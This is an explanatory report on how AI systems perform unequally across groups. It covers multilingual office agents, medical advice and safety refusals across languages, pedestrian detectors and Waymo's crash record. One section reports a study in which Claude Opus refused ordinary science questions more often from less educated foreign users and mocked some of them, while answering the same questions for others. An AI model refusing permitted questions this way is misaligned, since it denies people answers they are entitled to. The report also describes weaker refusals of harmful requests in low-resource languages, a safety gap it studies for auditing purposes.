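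Another approach is to investigate each failure. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks in a simulated phone with email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. A program diagnosed Claude Opus 4.7's failures by comparing failed runs with successful English runs of the same task. It attributed 55% of the gap between English and the other languages to the model, 35% to translation errors and 10% to a grader that had rejected correct work. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of a sample of these diagnoses.

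### The same question from different people

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a model's answers depend on who is asking. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice. Each prompt contained an instruction to pick one choice, a short biography of the user, and the question, in that order. The control prompts omitted the biography.

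One biography described Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist in Boston, and another described Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". Others described Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling. On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse when given Jimmy's or Alexei's biography than when given none.

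These four people differ in many ways, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote biographies that varied only in education and country. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
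| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 scored about the same for everyone. Claude Opus scored 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian but less than one point lower for the educated one, so the two traits together lowered its score far more than either alone. Llama scored much lower with any biography, and lower for the educated American than for the less educated one, possibly because of the extra text. Comparing two biographies is therefore fairest, because comparing a biography with none mixes the effect of the person described with the effect of a longer prompt.

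Claude Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control condition and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused under 2% of questions from each type of user. Claude declined to tell one less educated user which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, but answered the other users correctly. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

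The questions were in the same plain English every time, and Claude demonstrably had many of the answers it withheld, so the withholding is closer to a learned preference than to a capability gap. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations may hold much the same information about their users. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are little evidence of how current models behave.

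### Typos, tone and gender in messages from patients

People also reveal something about themselves in how they write. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions attached and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on a patient's sex. The researchers rewrote each in nine ways meant to keep the medical facts intact. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each version three times. The researchers then recorded whether each response advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised seeing a clinician, and whether it advised a test or referral.

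The table shows how seven of the rewrites affected the decision about managing at home. The figures are percentage points above the variation the researchers found by asking the original question again.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patients wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
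| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Typing errors changed the advice fairly often but led to few additional dangerous mistakes. Dramatic language did the most harm. After most of the rewrites, models were more likely to wrongly tell women than men not to see a clinician.

This study relied on Llama 3-8B to write four of the nine kinds of rewrite and to extract the decisions from all the responses. No doctors read the rewritten messages, so the study could not show whether a doctor would also have changed the advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) added that comparison and found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only gender or style changed.

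Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison with ten physicians and five models. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 points when the messages became more dramatic. To exclude rewrites that had changed the medical facts, the researchers kept only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

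The two studies' findings can both be true, although they differ on the direction of the harm. Rewriting led to too little care in *The Medium is the Message*, while most models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended too much, and rewriting often made this worse. These results are compatible because *The Medium is the Message* counted reductions in care but did not report increases separately, and a model that gives inconsistent recommendations will make more mistakes in both directions. *The Medium is the Message* cautions that its results show general unreliability rather than a predictable effect of any particular style.

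### Knowledge and tasks in other languages

A test translated from English mostly covers facts that English speakers consider important. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) instead gathered over 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and had native speakers check the collected material. They then used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English. A model that answers a question correctly only in English is probably limited by the original language, while one that fails in both languages probably lacks the fact.

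The strongest commercial models did better in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% in the original languages and 71.2% in English, and GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% and 71.3%. Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, did better in English. Llama 3.1-8B scored 47.0% in English and 34.7% in the original languages, compared with 25% for guessing. People who use a small free model in their own language may therefore get far worse answers than the results for commercial models suggest.

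Some of the commercial models' advantage in the original languages may come from poor translation. Gemini also scored 5.6 points lower in English on questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where local knowledge should make no difference. Romanou and colleagues did not have people check all the translations.

The English versions also helped identify missing knowledge. For 13.6% of questions about particular regions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, the share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Asking these questions in English would not help people there, because the models seem to lack the facts.

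All seven agents that Caciolai and colleagues tested on office tasks did worse outside English. With three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages, a gap of 9.1 points. The gap was 14.0 points with only one attempt and 17.5 when the agent had to succeed every time, so the main loss was in reliability. Across the seven agents, the gap with three attempts ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. Scores fell most in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin.

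### Missed danger signs and weaker refusals

Evidence on crisis recognition is more limited. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) compared how people and models rated the urgency of crisis messages in different languages. In one example, human raters rated a sentence's urgency as high in every language, while the models' labels ranged from "not urgent" to "critical". One example cannot show how often this happens, and the human evaluation was small.

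*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested small language models on transcripts of calls in Levantine Arabic. Some caught every at-risk caller, but only by flagging all or nearly all callers. About half of their warnings were therefore wrong, and they would be little help in identifying which callers were at risk. Translating the transcripts into English preserved performance in some cases, which could let services use existing English models, but this needs testing on other calls.

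Auditors test safety behaviour by comparing how often a model refuses harmful requests in different languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a large share of online text, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. In these low-resource languages, they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. An audit needs to measure refusals of harmless requests too, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

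Current commercial models may have closed much of this gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and found that the rate of unsafe responses differed by no more than 1% between high- and low-resource languages for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. *LSR* (2026), however, reported that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. A good result in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in Yoruba, and developers need to test each language they serve.

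A model can fail to refuse a request without giving harmful help. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), most responses to Somali prompts from three of four open-weight models were incoherent, off topic or in an unrelated language. These responses were not refusals, but they contained little that anyone could use. Refusal counts can also miss harm, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out, when a model quietly agrees with a user's dangerous assumption. Someone who describes a harmful plan as if it were sensible may need the model to disagree, even if they never request anything it could refuse.

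### Misunderstanding or different treatment

When a model gives worse answers to messages written in a dialect, the cause may be misunderstanding or a learned preference. Comparing its answers to dialect and standard English messages cannot separate these explanations, because dialect changes both how hard a message is to read and what it suggests about the writer.

When a model gives worse answers to messages in dialect, it may be misunderstanding the dialect or treating the writer differently. An auditor can distinguish these causes by testing each message in dialect and in standard English, with and without a statement of the writer's background. If adding the background makes the answers to the standard English version worse, the model is treating the writer differently. If the background makes no difference but the dialect does, misunderstanding is more likely, although the model may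 still infer the background from the dialect alone. The auditor can also ask the model to restate the message. A correct restatement followed by bad advice suggests that the wording was not the main obstacle, though a model may interpret a message more accurately when asked to restate it than when asked for advice.

The studies of biographies and patient messages cover parts of this design. Changing "he" to "she" doesn't make a message harder to read, so a consistent difference in advice would suggest that the model treats women and men differently. Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender cues, asked the models to guess each patient's gender, and found similar gaps between patients the models guessed were women and patients they guessed were men. The models may have been responding to an impression of the writer, but their guesses could also reflect differences in the patients'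 symptoms or style. The effects of extra spaces and typing errors are harder to interpret, because these changes could make a message harder to read or suggest a less educated writer.

Models can also fail to refuse a harmful request because they detect the harm too weakly. Aziz and colleagues found that the internal activity of their three models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, even in many cases where the models did not refuse. The signal was weaker than in high-resource languages, much as a detector's score for a child can fall below the decision threshold. The models had not completely failed to recognise the harm, and nothing suggests that they had learned to treat speakers of those languages worse. Outside auditors usually cannot examine a commercial model's internal activity, so they often cannot tell which explanation is right.

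### Whether newer and larger models narrow the gaps

Newer commercial models have almost closed the language gap on easy tests. On the corrected school maths problems, GPT-5 scored at least 98.4% in every language. Smaller models still had gaps. For example, GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English but 81.2% in Swahili. On the harder office tasks, even the best commercial agents had gaps of about 9 points or more, so results on easy tests do not reliably predict the gaps on harder work.

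The evidence on model size is mixed. Romanou and colleagues compared small and large open-weight models on questions that need no regional knowledge. This table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was in English than in the original languages. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
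|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion) | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8 and 32 billion) | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Apertus (8 and 70 billion) | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The larger model has a smaller gap in four of the five model families, and the gap is unchanged in the fifth. The relative improvement is modest. For Gemma 3, the error rate in the original languages was 1.22 times the English rate in the smaller model and 1.13 times in the larger. The estimate from the researchers' own statistical model, which pooled the open-weight models, also showed a slight narrowing, but it was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

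The office tasks gave a different result. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5. From the smallest to the largest, success on a single attempt rose from about 18% to 32% in English and from about 10% to 19% in the other languages, so the gap grew from 8.1 to 12.7 points. Success in the other languages improved slightly relative to English, from 55% to 60% of the English rate, but the failure rate went from 1.10 to 1.19 times the English rate. The same results can therefore support the claim that scale narrowed the gap or that it widened it, depending on the measure.

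A larger speech recognition model can make one group worse off. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper's error rate on Indian accents fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in the largest. In the same tests, the larger Qwen3-ASR model had smaller relative gaps by accent and ethnicity than the smaller one.

Training data probably explains some of these differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that larger Qwen 3.5 models improved more in Arabic and Hindi than in English on moral reasoning tasks, but that some small models outperformed larger ones from other families. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) varied the number of languages in the later stages of training. Adding languages generally helped low-resource languages most and didn't reduce performance in the others, although the smallest model got slightly worse at one task after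 the first few additions. Developers can therefore narrow a language gap by adding languages during training, without using a larger model.

### What developers publish

Developers report some results by language, mostly for short questions. According to Peter and colleagues, the developers of models including Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have published scores on MGSM, the maths test with the faulty translations. Gaps between languages in those scores could therefore come partly from translation errors.

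Caciolai and colleagues write that developers of leading agents, if they test languages other than English, mostly use question-and-answer sets such as Global-MMLU. They cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests and risks, as an example. Global-MMLU consists of translated questions with an American focus, so a good score is weak evidence of local knowledge or of an agent's ability to complete a task in that language. The researchers found no multilingual results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In their own tests, GPT-5.4 completed 68.4% of office tasks in English and 58.5% in the other languages.

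## From an error gap to an estimate of harm

A gap in error rates is not yet a gap in harm. A car's detector can miss children more often than adults without the car injuring more of them. It can also miss two groups equally often while the car injures far more people in one of them. To get from errors to injuries, an auditor has to estimate how often people in each group meet the system and what happens after it makes a mistake:

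expected harm = exposure × chance of an error × chance that the error reaches a person × severity.

Exposure is how often members of a group encounter the system in situations where an error could hurt them. With a self-driving car, an error reaches a person when the car fails to detect them in time and hits them. Severity is how badly the collision injures them.

BMW's engineers use almost the same chain for the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*). They multiply the rate of a hazardous scenario by the probabilities of a dangerous reaction, a collision and an injury. In one illustration, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours of driving. If the car never reacts, always hits the tree, and one such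 collision in ten causes a severe injury, the result is 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. The illustration assumes 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours for human drivers, so the engineers accept the risk from trees without adding a safeguard.

### Equal miss rates, unequal harm

The table applies the formula to three groups of pedestrians in one city, with invented numbers. A failed detection means that the car as a whole detects the person too late or never, not just that it misses them in one camera image.

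| Group | Encounters with cars | Failed detections | Collisions | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 10 million | 100 (1 in 100,000) | 20 (20%) | 2 (10%) |
| Older adults | 10 million | 100 (1 in 100,000) | 30 (30%) | 9 (30%) |
| Children | 2 million | 100 (1 in 20,000) | 20 (20%) | 2 (10%) |

The cars fail to detect younger and older adults at the same rate, but older adults suffer 4.5 times as many serious injuries because they are slower to get out of the way and more fragile when hit. The cars fail to detect children at five times the rate for younger adults, but children encounter the cars a fifth as often, so each group suffers two serious injuries.

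Low exposure doesn't make children as safe as younger adults, because each time a child steps in front of a car, the risk of serious injury is five times as high. A city can use the total to see where most of its injuries occur, but a parent needs the rate per encounter to judge how dangerous it is to let a child cross. The danger can also be the reason exposure is low. If parents keep children off the street because of the cars, injuries fall, but the formula doesn't count what the children lose by staying away.

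Werling and colleagues warn that multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when several terms depend on the same thing. For example, darkness can make a miss more likely and also make a miss more likely to end in a collision. Suppose that a million encounters include 900,000 by day, with 9 misses, and 100,000 at night, with 10 misses. If 10% of the daytime misses and 50% of the nighttime misses end in a collision, the expected total is 5.9 collisions. Multiplying all 19 misses by the chance that a miss ends in a collision, averaged over all encounters (14%), would predict only 2.7. The estimate would be furthest off for groups who walk mostly after dark.

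### Ten chances to see a child

A moving car gets many chances to see each pedestrian, so the single-frame miss rates from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults) are only a starting point. If a car has ten independent frames in which to see each person, the chance of missing someone in all ten is

children: 0.4389¹⁰ ≈ 0.03%

adults: 0.2375¹⁰ ≈ 0.00006%.

The difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to less than 0.03 points, while the ratio has grown from 1.8 to more than 400. In a million encounters with each group, the car would fail to detect about 265 children and probably at most one adult. The rest of the formula should use these two counts.

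If the errors are fully correlated, the extra frames don't help. The detector misses the same people in all ten frames, so the miss rates stay at 43.89% and 23.75%.

Real errors lie between these extremes. Suppose that 5% of children and 2% of adults are undetectable in every frame because of their clothing or what they are standing in front of. Suppose also that the detector misses everyone else at random, at rates that keep the overall single-frame miss rates at 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults. After ten frames, the detector has still not found 5.0% of the children and 2.0% of the adults. For children, that is almost 190 times the figure under independence. The result after ten frames depends mostly on how many people the detector misses persistently, but an audit of single images would give identical results in both cases.

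There is good reason to expect misses to persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so results from nearby moments are highly correlated. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a driving simulator to replace a self-driving program's perception with an artificial version that randomly lost sight of the vehicle ahead. They varied how often this happened and how long it lasted. When the program saw the vehicle more than about 75% of the time, collisions depended more on the length of each interruption than on the total share of time the vehicle went undetected.

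### What tracking, lidar and radar change

Self-driving cars use a tracker, a program that links detections over time and keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A tracker therefore makes short gaps in detection mostly harmless. But it can only keep track of objects the detector has found at least once, so it doesn't help a child who steps out from behind a van and is never detected.

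Trackers can also go wrong by assuming that misses are independent. Motro and Ghosh describe a vehicle that a detector followed for some time, lost for three frames and then found again. If the tracker assumes that each miss has an independent 5% chance, three in a row are so unlikely that it calculates an 11% probability that the vehicle is still there. In their version, which allows misses to persist across frames, the probability is 87.5%.

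Lidar and radar can greatly help a car detect people if they fail in different situations from the camera. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1 in 90,000. But if two of the sensors both miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, for the same reason, the car fails to brake at least that often, which is about 90 times as often as estimated.

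Children's small size is a plausible reason why both cameras and lidar would miss them more often than adults. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a distant object covers fewer camera pixels and reflects fewer lidar points, and that larger objects are easier to see from far away. Adding lidar could therefore reduce misses for everyone and still leave children more likely to be missed than adults.

The software that combines the sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) observes that feeding camera, radar and lidar into one channel removes the independence between them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears healthy. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that separate neural networks can make related errors even when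 they receive different data, though its experiments did not compare cameras with lidar or radar.

### The value implied by a budget

Developers have to decide which misses to reduce first, and that decision can seem to reveal their values. Suppose a team has money for only one of two improvements. One would prevent 100 misses of adults, and the other would prevent 60 misses of children. Let w be how much missing one child counts relative to missing one adult. If the team chooses to help the adults, it acts as if 60w is less than 100, so w is less than about 1.67.

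This choice does not show that the team values children less than adults. A team that counted every miss equally would make the same choice, and so would one that counted a child's miss as 1.5 adult misses. The choice rules out only higher weights. If the team had chosen to prevent 50 adult misses over 60 child misses, w would have to be below 0.83, which would suggest that it valued children less.

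The inference also assumes that a miss is equally dangerous for both groups. If a missed child is twice as likely as a missed adult to be seriously injured, preventing 60 child misses avoids as many serious injuries as preventing 120 adult misses. Choosing to help the adults would then imply that an injury to a child counts less than 83% as much as the same injury to an adult. A team that has only counted misses may not realise this.

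The calculation also holds only if the team knew both figures, could not split the money, and had no other reason for its choice, such as a legal deadline. The team's estimates are uncertain too. If the second improvement might prevent anywhere from 40 to 80 child misses, the limit on w could be anything from 2.5 to 1.25. Some teams would reject any fixed weight per miss, because they think the group with the higher risk should come first. The calculation is more useful before the decision than after it, because the team then has to state a weight it is willing to defend.

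### How human drivers treat pedestrians

Whether a car with a detection gap makes a group worse off depends on what it replaces, and it mostly replaces human drivers. Human drivers don't treat all pedestrians alike. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three white men to a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. Each stepped up to the kerb and waited for a driver to stop.

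Over 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the white men. The Black men waited 9.79 seconds, 32% longer than the white men, who waited 7.40. The first car stopped for 48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the white men's, but this difference was not significant. The gap came mainly from longer waits after the first driver failed to stop.

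The study compared only six men at one crosswalk, and its analysis counted each crossing as a separate observation, so the way one man stood or looked at drivers could explain part of the result. A second phase added women. NITC, the transport research centre that funded the work, reports that the first car was more likely to stop for white pedestrians than for Black pedestrians, and that drivers stopped past the line more often when the pedestrian was Black.

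The evidence from Las Vegas is weaker. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) tested one Black woman and one white woman at two crosswalks, one in a rich district and one in a poor district. According to Denning, in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, there was no significant racial difference at the crosswalk in the poor district. More cars drove through while the Black woman was already in the road in the rich district than in the poor one, but the white woman saw no such difference between the districts. With only one woman of each race, the experiment cannot separate the effect of race from that of other differences between the two women.

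Longer waits are a burden in themselves, and they could lead people to cross when it is unsafe. Goddard and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Black and Hispanic men in the US died as pedestrians at about twice the rate of white men between 2000 and 2010, but their experiment did not test that link.

A self-driving car that yielded equally to everyone would remove this disparity, even if it were otherwise no safer than a human driver, but one that learned from human driving might keep it. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, gave language models 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman,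 and about 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. GPT-4o almost always stopped. These were general-purpose models answering questions about text, so the results are a warning to developers who want to build on them rather than evidence about cars now in service. Because the models were given a description of each pedestrian, the differences are learned preferences rather than failures of detection, and an audit of miss rates would not find them.

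### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It found 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

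| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The first row is calculated from Waymo's published reduction, and the table leaves out some smaller types.

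The human figures include an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

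Both comparisons measure these cars against all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. That is the right baseline for someone crossing the street today, because it shows whether the cars are safer than the traffic they join. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

Waymo does not publish a breakdown of injured pedestrians by age, disability or race. It draws on federal reports that record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt at each level of severity. Its data include postcodes for most crashes, which a researcher could compare with census figures, but the people hit by cars in a district may differ from the people who live there.

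The total still gives some information about groups. Human drivers would have been expected to injure pedestrians in 93 crashes, and Waymo's cars did so in seven. Even if all seven had injured children, children would be worse off than with human drivers only if they accounted for fewer than seven of the 93. The record is therefore good evidence against an increase in harm for any group that makes up more than about 8% of pedestrian injuries, though chance could have strongly affected a count as small as seven. It cannot rule out an increase for a much smaller group, such as wheelchair users.

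### Who bears the risk that remains

A system can lower everyone's risk and still change how the remaining harm is divided. In Waymo's record, rear-end crashes fell by about half, while most other types fell by much more. Rear-end crashes therefore make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with the 17% they would have made up with human drivers. Pedestrian crashes make up 4% instead of 9%. The remaining harm has shifted towards people in vehicles, mostly because other drivers run into Waymo's cars. Of the 78 serious crashes that the company reported between August 2025 and March 2026, 48 were of this kind, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Even so, *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones.

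A change within the pedestrian group would be much harder to see. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure 100 adults and 20 children, while one self-driving car would injure 20 adults and 10 children, and another would injure 10 adults and 22 children. The first car reduces total injuries by 75% and the second by 73%, but the first halves injuries to children and the second raises them by 10%. The usual safety standard does not distinguish between the two cars either. Werling and colleagues describe this standard as a "positive risk balance", which requires a system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers on average. They apply it separately to slight, severe and fatal injuries, but not to different groups of victims.

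The way a car plans its path can also shift risk between the car and other road users, even with no change in its detector. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenes with two planners, one that minimised only the car's own risk and one that gave equal weight to the risk of others. The second raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the exact figures may not hold on real streets.

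To find such shifts, investigators need to know who was hurt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives an idea of what a useful record contains. It describes a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The preliminary account includes her age, her path, the car's speed and what blocked the view, but not yet when the car first detected her or how long she had been visible by then.

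That delay is the most useful thing to record, because it connects a crash to the detector. Engineers could also use the car's sensor logs to replay the scene with an adult in the girl's place and check whether the car would have braked sooner. One replay would be weak evidence about children in general, but several hundred, including near misses, could show whether the car consistently reacts later to children than to adults. Near misses matter because injuries are now so rare that collecting enough of them would take years.

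Investigators would also need the number of people injured in each crash, their ages and any mobility aids they used, and an estimate of how often each group crosses in front of the cars. Companies could make that estimate by labelling a random sample of their own camera footage, though they would have the same difficulties labelling age and skin tone as auditors of pedestrian detectors. Records of crashes involving human drivers would need the same categories to allow a comparison. The IIHS points out that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so even basic figures are missing for most of the industry. Crash reports also leave out people who were never hit, so finding out whether a car makes some pedestrians wait longer would take a separate test at the kerb, like the one in Portland.

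## Finding the cause of a gap and choosing a remedy

A developer who finds a harmful gap has to identify its cause before choosing a remedy. Adding photographs of children to the training data won't help if the car's camera cannot pick out a dark coat at night. If the car recognises a pedestrian but doesn't brake, a better camera won't solve the problem. The developer can investigate by following the information through the system, from the sensor to the trained detector, then to the threshold, and finally to the software that decides whether to brake.

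### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into bias, variance and noise. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample. Bias, which here does not mean prejudice, is how often the models' majority vote differs from the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Variance is how often individual models differ from the majority vote. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the inputs do not fully determine the answer.

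Suppose a developer trains ten detectors on different samples of street images. If all ten miss a boy on a scooter whom a more flexible detector finds, the cause is bias. If four of the ten miss a girl at a kerb, the cause is variance. If a child's coat is so dark that the pixels look the same as the hedge behind, the cause is noise. The gap between children and adults is then

(noise for children − noise for adults) + (bias for children − bias for adults) + (variance for children − variance for adults).

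When predictions are scored as right or wrong, the full version weights these terms, because a model that departs from a wrong majority vote can be right by luck.

More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes a new measurement, such as a lidar reading. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes noise as irreducible, which is true only while the inputs stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model without extra information can equalize their error only by predicting less well than it could. Without that information, forcing the error rates to be equal would mean levelling down.

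A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Bias and noise are hard to separate because nobody knows what the best possible detector would do. But noise is the same for any two models tested on the same inputs, so it cancels when a developer compares the models. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, MGAN's miss rate for children was about 20 percentage points higher than Cascade R-CNN's on the same images. Unless Cascade R-CNN achieved its lower miss rate by raising many more false alarms, that difference was avoidable with the same camera.

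### A weak signal

If the sensor records too little of a person, misses will be concentrated among small, dark or low-contrast figures in every group. The most direct test compares children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. If the gap disappears, the cause is size, and the developer should consider a sharper camera, another kind of sensor or a lower speed. If children are still missed more often, the training is probably part of the cause too.

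Darkness explains little of the age gap. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the gap between children and adults was 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night. It was about 18 points in both the lowest-contrast and the highest-contrast images. The paper suggests brightening images and raising their contrast before detection, but does not test this. Editing cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, although it might help a detector trained mostly on bright scenes. A developer can easily check by running the same detector on edited copies of the test images.

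### Too few examples

If the detector has seen too few children, its miss rate for them should fall as the developer adds more. Chen and colleagues describe this with a learning curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β set how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 40% of children after training on 1,000 of them, 25% after 4,000 and 17.5% after 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the part of the miss rate above 10%, so 10% is the floor. If the floor for adults is 5%, no amount of similar data will close the last 5 points of the gap.

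A developer with 16,000 images of children can estimate this curve by retraining on subsets of different sizes before paying for more images. The floor is the least certain part of the estimate because, at realistic sample sizes, most of the model's error still comes from the term that falls as data is added.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on US census data, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated from the fitted curve that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was larger among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, than in other occupations, where it missed 54% and 46%. They suggested recording managers' jobs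 in finer detail rather than collecting more of the same data. For a model that predicted ratings from book reviews, by contrast, they estimated that more examples from the less represented gender of author could remove the gap completely.

A group that is rare in the data does not necessarily have too few examples. In the same paper, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Among ethnic groups, its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%.

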